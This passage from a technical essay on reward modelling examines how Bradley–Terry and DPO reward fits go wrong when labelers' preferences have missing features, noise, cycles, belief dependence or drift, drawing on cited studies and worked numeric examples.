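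*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) finds the same dependence in DPO. In its example, three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly makes the first more likely than the third, but this makes the second, which is the best, the least likely. With η = 1, the average reward falls from 1 under the original policy to about 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are instead between the first and second answers, it rises to about 1.20. The original policy gives every answer a probability of one third, so poor coverage can't explain the difference.

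### Missing and changing features

Leaving out a feature distorts the weights on the others. For example, a reward that depends only on detail could be fitted to the labeler with weights of 2 on detail and −1 on caution, using pairs of answers that differ by one unit on each feature. If the more detailed answer is always more cautious, the estimated weight on detail is 1, and if it is always less cautious, the estimate is 3. If it is more cautious in half the pairs and less cautious in the rest, the estimate is 1.67 rather than 2, because the missing feature makes the labeler look less consistent. A welfare average therefore tends to give less weight to people whose tastes the features describe poorly.

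*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a linear model on real users' choices. The 87 participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. A language model scored each pair on about a dozen features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers fitted a single set of weights, shared by everybody, to 291 clear preferences. The linear model predicted 72.8% of the choices of participants it had not been trained on, while a language model that judged the answers directly got 59.6% right.

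How much a model with more features could improve on the linear model depends on how consistent people are. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again after three days. When they had first called one answer much better, they chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases, or 74%. If the two judgements were independent draws with the same probability, the best possible accuracy on such choices is somewhere between 74% and 85%. The linear model may therefore be close to the best possible accuracy, or it may fall short by up to 12 percentage points because of missing features or differences between people. With only 46 repeats, these limits are uncertain by several points.

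In this study, the language model also generated a new list of features in each round of cross-validation, based on that round's training participants, so weights from different rounds can't be averaged. The same problem arises when training changes the network that produces a reward model's features, because a θ_i estimated on the old features has no clear meaning on the new ones.

### Choices that do not follow the logistic curve

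Suppose labelers answer at random in 1% of comparisons, perhaps because they click the wrong button, and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. They never pick either option more than 99.5% of the time, so a fitted reward difference never exceeds 5.3. If one labeler prefers b by 12 and two others prefer a by 4 each, b has the higher total by 4. But the fitted differences are 5.3 for the first labeler and 3.8 for each of the others, so a has the higher fitted total by 2.2.

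*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. The logistic curve illustrates both cases. When a choice is nearly certain, a tiny error in its probability implies a large error in reward, but at a probability of 90%, an error of one percentage point shifts the reward difference by only about 0.11.

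In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that were told the planner's kind of irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann choice, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

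Some evidence suggests that real choices depart from the Bradley–Terry curve. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In their larger study, 52 people saw six of the comparisons up to 20 times each over two weeks. The researchers fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to each person, then regressed how often the person gave their more common answer on the fitted difference between the two patients. When that difference is zero, the model predicts that answers are coin tosses, so the more common answer should come up 59% of the time on average in 20 responses. The regression line gives 86%. People were probably more consistent in close cases than their fitted rewards imply. The line may overstate their consistency in these cases, because consistency can rise quickly and then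 level off as the difference grows, and because errors in the fitted weights can make a clear preference look like a tie.

### Cycles

Suppose a labeler's ranking of three answers depends on their mood. On a third of days it is A, B, C; on another third, B, C, A; and on the rest, C, A, B. The labeler then picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Xiao and colleagues get the same proportions from three groups of people with fixed rankings, and no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce them.

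If the designer shows all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the three answers equal rewards. If the designer never shows A with C, the fit ranks A first and predicts that the labeler picks A over C 80% of the time, but the true rate is 33%. Leaving out a different pair changes which answer ranks first. In every case, a chain of comparisons connects all three answers, so every coverage coefficient for the difference between two answers is finite.

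*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices as the result of combining several coherent orderings. It forces a model to choose between items from a fixed set, then fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to separate those orderings. This matters when language models act as labelers, but neither this result nor cycles in a group's votes show how often one person's preferences are cyclic.

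A labeler with a consistent ranking can also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If someone picks A over B, B over C and A over C 73% of the time each, the first two figures imply under the model that the third should be 88%. Fang and colleagues point out that the model has far fewer free parameters than there are pairs. Ten options have 45 pair probabilities but only nine free rewards.

In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) develop a test of whether comparisons of m options could come from any Bradley–Terry model. With q comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(mq). They also show that a departure of order 1/√m can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking. A departure that makes the rankings differ may therefore be hard to detect with only a few comparisons per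 pair. Testing one labeler also takes many answers, since 20 options make 190 pairs.

Passing such a test doesn't show that the rewards describe anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the data fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward of an answer y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer who takes every preferred answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model therefore gets a perfect fit, even though no labeler compared the answers.

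### Beliefs about the system

When labelers compare parts of a longer task, their answers may depend on what they expect the system to do next. Suppose a labeler values the time saved by a fast route at 1 and a crash at −20. If they expect a 1% risk of a crash on the fast route and none on the slow one, the fast route is better by 0.8 and they pick it 69% of the time. If they expect a 10% risk, the fast route is worse by 1 and they pick it 27% of the time. The labeler's values are the same in both cases, but a fit that ignores their beliefs gives speed a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second.

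Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with three groups of 46 people in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). One group first watched a self-driving car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no such video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, each showing two legal drives, one faster and one more careful. People who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group preferred careful driving more strongly than a random member of the safe group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the group without a video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

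Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labelers in a small grid world with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, labelers who knew this produced a policy with an average return of 7.9, while labelers who expected random moves 30% of the time produced one with an average return of 1.7. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labelers who expected no random moves led to a higher return than those who expected the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

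With separate rewards, two labelers with the same values but different expectations will appear to disagree about what is good. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers typical examples of the system's behaviour before they answer. This should bring their expectations closer together, but it will also change the rewards the designer fits.

### Answers that change over time

In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on the three controversial comparisons and less than 1% of the time on the uncontroversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer. A Bradley–Terry labeler with a constant reward difference of 1.8 also gives the less likely answer 14% of the time, so this isn't evidence that people's weights changed.

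To look for real change, the researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each session. Models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 83% of possible comparisons on average, compared with 89% for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error. But agreement would probably also be below 89% for a person with constant weights and ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, so the gap doesn't show how much of the instability is real change.

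In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study in which 404 people each completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney comparisons using eight features. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. This effect is weak, but it is better evidence of change because constant weights would not produce it. For the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, prediction errors also rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

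Two other findings are less informative. The error rate of a Bradley–Terry model with a neural-network reward was 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 most stable, but people selected for inconsistent answers would be harder to predict anyway. The researchers also report that the least stable group's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, but their measure adds up squared changes, so it can never fall, and noise alone would make it rise.

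If the weights do change, fitting all sessions together doesn't recover their average. A labeler whose weight on waiting time is 2 in one week and 0 in the next gets an estimate of 0.80, rather than 1, from equal numbers of comparisons. The average also may not be the right target. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, and Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired or may have worked out what they thought. The designer should trust the earlier answers if the participants were tired and the later ones if they had worked out their views, but the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

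### What richer features repair, and what they cost

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out that the reward has to be linear in the chosen features, not in the raw properties of an answer, so the linear assumption is weaker than it looks. Adding squared length as a feature solves the problem in the first example, because 4 · length − length² gives 3, 4 and 3, which have the right differences. The designer still has to show the labeler both kinds of pair. With only one kind, the two weights are not determined and some coverage coefficients become infinite, exposing a gap in the data that was not visible in the model with length alone.

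A reward model made of a frozen network with a trained linear layer on top has exactly the form the theory assumes. If a labeler's reward is linear in the network's features and their choices follow the logistic curve, the guarantees for known features apply as stated. Otherwise, the fit only approaches the closest linear reward.

Gopalan and colleagues add flexibility to DPO by giving each answer in the training data its own adjustable correction to the reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 39% correctly, compared with 27% after ordinary DPO and 25% before training. This suggests that extra flexibility can help in practice, but MMLU-Pro accuracy doesn't measure how well a reward fits any particular labeler.

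Describing the answers in more detail can't make the model fit cyclic preferences or random slips, because each answer still has a single reward. The designer could add a labeler's beliefs or the date of a session to the context, but each addition means more weights to estimate.

Adding all squares and pairwise products raises the number of weights from 15 to 135. For normally distributed features, even a labeler who picks at random then needs about 270 comparisons before a separate MLE is likely to exist, while some labelers in the Community Alignment data made only 20. By the rough calculation in the section on coverage, the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with d², where d is the number of features, even if every pair varies all the features at once. Going from 15 to 135 features therefore multiplies the number needed by 81. The true factor may be higher, because squares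 and products can't vary independently of the original features.

In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the same extension would turn eight features into 44. By the same rule, a fit would need about 88 comparisons, but each session had only 60. The researchers looked for changes in people's weights by fitting each session separately, and with 44 features they would have needed a prior or a penalty to do so.
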